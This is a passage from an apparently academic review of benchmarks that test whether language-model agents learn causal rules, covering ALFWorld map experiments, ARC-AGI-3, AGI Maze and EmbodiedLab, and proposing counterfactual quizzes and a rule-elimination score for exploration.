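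The comparison between ACT-4B and MAP-4B controls for the original model, the number of training examples and the training settings, but not for what the examples contain. Runs that begin with exploration show an agent checking one receptacle after another, which is what an agent has to do when an object has disappeared. An expert doing a task probably has much less reason to do this. MAP-4B may have coped better because it had more practice at searching.

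These agents also appear to have had no written map. Their success rates with nothing moved are identical to those Liu and colleagues report for the same three models under ReAct. With a map, MAP-4B completed 94.1% of its tasks. If the agents had no map, the experiment measures the effects of training and can't support the claim that a map contains causal knowledge. The agent that adapted best would also be a step-by-step agent, the kind that supposedly has only observational data.

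The other two measures are hard to interpret. An agent counts as having searched again if it goes to at least one other location after the move. As described, this might include a trip the chore required anyway, such as going to the microwave. An agent that works faster will also take fewer steps after the move, even if the move doesn't affect it. Comparing this count with the steps remaining when nothing had moved would correct for the difference in speed.

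Chance could also explain some of the result. The drops for ACT-4B and MAP-4B differ by 5.8 points, and the standard error of that difference is about 7 points if each success rate comes from a single run of the 134 test games. The standard error would be smaller if the models tended to fail the same games, or if the rates are averages over several runs.

Even a large and certain advantage wouldn't show that an agent knows a causal rule. A program could pass this test just by going where the object should be and, if it isn't there, searching the other receptacles in order. This program has no information about what moves objects or what any action does. To test for knowledge of a causal rule, the tester could make objects move according to one. For example, somebody might put the mug back in a cupboard whenever the agent leaves the kitchen. An agent that had learned this rule would go straight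 to the cupboard, while one that had only learned to search could start anywhere.

Zhang and colleagues moved or turned objects in Theory of Space, as the previous section described, and found that models partly kept their old entries. They measured this for positions by comparing the remaining error with the object's old place. Let $b^{\text{old}}$ and $b^{\text{new}}$ be the recorded positions before and after the model looks around again, and let $\theta$ be the angle, seen from the object's true new position, between those two records. The inertia score is

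$$s = \cos\theta \cdot \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert b^{\text{new}} - b^{\text{old}}\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the model's typical error for objects that didn't move. Suppose a lamp moves from (0, 0) to (4, 0) and $\sigma$ is 1. A model that leaves the lamp at (0, 0) scores 1. One that moves it only to (1, 0) scores $e^{-0.5} = 0.61$, and one that overshoots to (5, 0) scores practically zero.

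In the vision version, Gemini 3 Pro's average for positions was 14.4%, less than half of GPT-5.2's. It also kept the old facing direction less often, for 51.1% of the turned objects. The models also kept looking for changes after they had seen enough. GPT-5.2 took about thirteen steps to look for changes in the vision version, about six of them after it had seen the last changed object. In the text version it took seven steps, fewer than one of them after that point.

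Inertia has little to do with causes, though it matters to anyone who relies on a map. Zhang and colleagues chose the changes at random, so there was no rule to learn. A model could understand every mechanism in a building and still fail to correct an old entry in its map.

### Games with unknown rules

Games whose rules the agent has to discover are a better test of causal learning. Liu and colleagues used ARC-AGI-3, a set of games played on a grid of coloured squares, with no instructions or stated goal. Scores depend on how efficiently an agent acts compared with people. Claude 4.6 Opus averaged about 0.8% over 25 games with ReAct and about 4.3% with MAP. It did better with MAP in 22 of the games, and its highest score in any game with MAP was 11.59%.

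These scores from May are now out of date. In July, *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (Potapov, 2026) stated that agents can largely solve ARC-AGI-3 by writing compact programs that simulate the game. Such a program is also a map, but like the rule in the example with the locks, it can predict the result of an action nobody has tried.

MAP's maps for these games include the rules the agent has inferred. Liu and colleagues quizzed only the ALFWorld maps, where a reader can often guess the answers. Checking the inferred rules against the game engine would have been more informative, because a model can't know from common sense what an abstract square does when the agent presses a button.

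### Questions that need a rule

A tester can test causal understanding more directly with nearly the same quiz format. The simplest way is to ask about actions the agent never tried but had enough evidence to predict. If two containers opened only while the lamp was on, the tester can ask whether a third would open with the lamp off. The tester should leave out any question that a reader answers correctly without having seen the environment.

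Another way is to change a rule and tell the reader about it. For example, the tester could say that the agent can now open containers only with empty hands, then ask which of several plans still work. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a causal model as a collection of mechanisms, each of which stays the same unless somebody intervenes on it. A reader with such a model can replace one rule and keep the others, while a reader with only a list of past results would have to work out which still hold without being given the reasons for them.

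The tester can also leave the agent to discover the change or new mechanism, as with the reassigned tools in ScrambleToolBench. Potapov plans a similar test for AGI Maze, a set of small text mazes in which the agent has to find a key, a treasure and the exit. Some mazes have rivers that carry the agent downstream in an undisclosed direction, and pits that drop it into other pits. A private set adds objects and types of square that researchers haven't seen, sometimes with no explanation of how they work.

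So far Potapov has tested models only on the training mazes, whose rules were available to them. In a few runs on five-by-four mazes with rivers and pits, GPT-5.5 succeeded about 30% of the time, and about 60% when it wrote notes before each move. Potapov concludes that models don't work out the information in these notes unless they write it down. The notes might also have helped by giving the model more room to reason.

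Counterfactual questions are harder still. Suppose the agent tried to open drawer 2 while carrying the mug, and the drawer stayed shut. Would it have opened if the agent's hands had been empty? To answer, the reader has to infer why the attempt failed and work out what would have happened with empty hands. The answer is no if the drawer was locked, but yes if the attempt failed because the engine doesn't let an agent open anything while carrying something.

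In a simulator, the tester can directly check an agent's answer about what would have happened if its hands had been empty, which is impossible in the real world because the moment has passed. The tester restores the saved state from just before the attempt, empties the agent's hands and runs the command again. If the engine uses random numbers, the tester has to restore the random number generator's state too. The quiz should include cases where the changed condition affects the result and cases where it doesn't.

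### Experiments the agent must design

The agent answers all these questions after it has explored, so they don't show whether it knows how to find out what causes what. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) partly addresses this with WorldTest, a framework in which people and models interact with an environment and then take tests about it. The paper examines how each participant explored as well as the scores. It also compares the participants with an agent that has access to the environment's true program, much as a map test can use an oracle map.

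*EmbodiedLab* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, October 2026) makes experimenting the whole task. Its simulated laboratory has 35 experiments in mechanics, electricity, optics, thermal physics and chemistry, each of which gives the agent a goal but no method. The agent controls a robot arm and reads the instruments through three cameras. In 30 of the experiments it has to determine something, such as the focal length of a lens or where a launched ball will land. In the other five it has to build or tune something, such as a bridge that carries as much weight as possible.

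Three conditions make guessing difficult: success depends on properties that are different every time, the agent can't see these properties at the start, and its actions produce evidence about them. For example, a beam's stiffness shows only when the agent puts a load on the beam. The agent also has to cite the readings behind its result, and the simulator checks that the agent's instruments produced them during that attempt. A map test could similarly ask the reader to point to the action that supports each answer.

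The best of seven agents, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded on 41.4% of the tasks, and four agents succeeded on fewer than 9%. Much of the difficulty was in handling the equipment. On five tasks where the agents normally succeeded at most 20% of the time, three agents reached at least 70% when the simulator carried out every operation for them. Telling the agents the method instead didn't help any of them. So, at least on those five tasks, the low scores are mainly evidence that the agents handled the equipment badly, and weaker evidence of whether they could plan an experiment.

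Some of the failures did concern experimental method. In about half of the strongest agents' failed runs, the agent collected enough readings but then got too inaccurate a result or didn't finish the experiment. In the tasks that asked for the best possible design, 80% of runs measured at most one design, and an agent that tests a single bridge can't tell whether another would have been stronger.

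Even success in EmbodiedLab isn't always evidence that an agent has discovered a cause. Someone who measures gravity with a pendulum uses a textbook law and only has to find one number. The design tasks require more, because Gao and colleagues made the equipment depart from the textbook in hidden ways.

The flat could have a small version of such a task. Suppose a cabinet opens when the lamp is on, the agent's hands are empty and the key is on the desk. The agent has to find out which of these three conditions are necessary, so there are $2^3 = 8$ possible rules. Opening the cabinet again with everything in place rules out none of them. Changing all three conditions at once is hardly better, because seven rules remain if the cabinet stays shut. Changing one condition at a time halves the number of possible rules with each attempt, so three attempts are enough to find the right one.

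A tester can score the exploration by how many rules it eliminates:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{\log_2(\text{rules remaining})}{\log_2(\text{rules at the start})}.$$

An agent that only repeats the successful attempt scores 0, one that changes a single condition scores 1/3, and one that changes each of the three conditions in turn scores 1. All three agents could truthfully write "the cabinet opens" in their maps, and all would get full marks on a question about what happened when they opened it.
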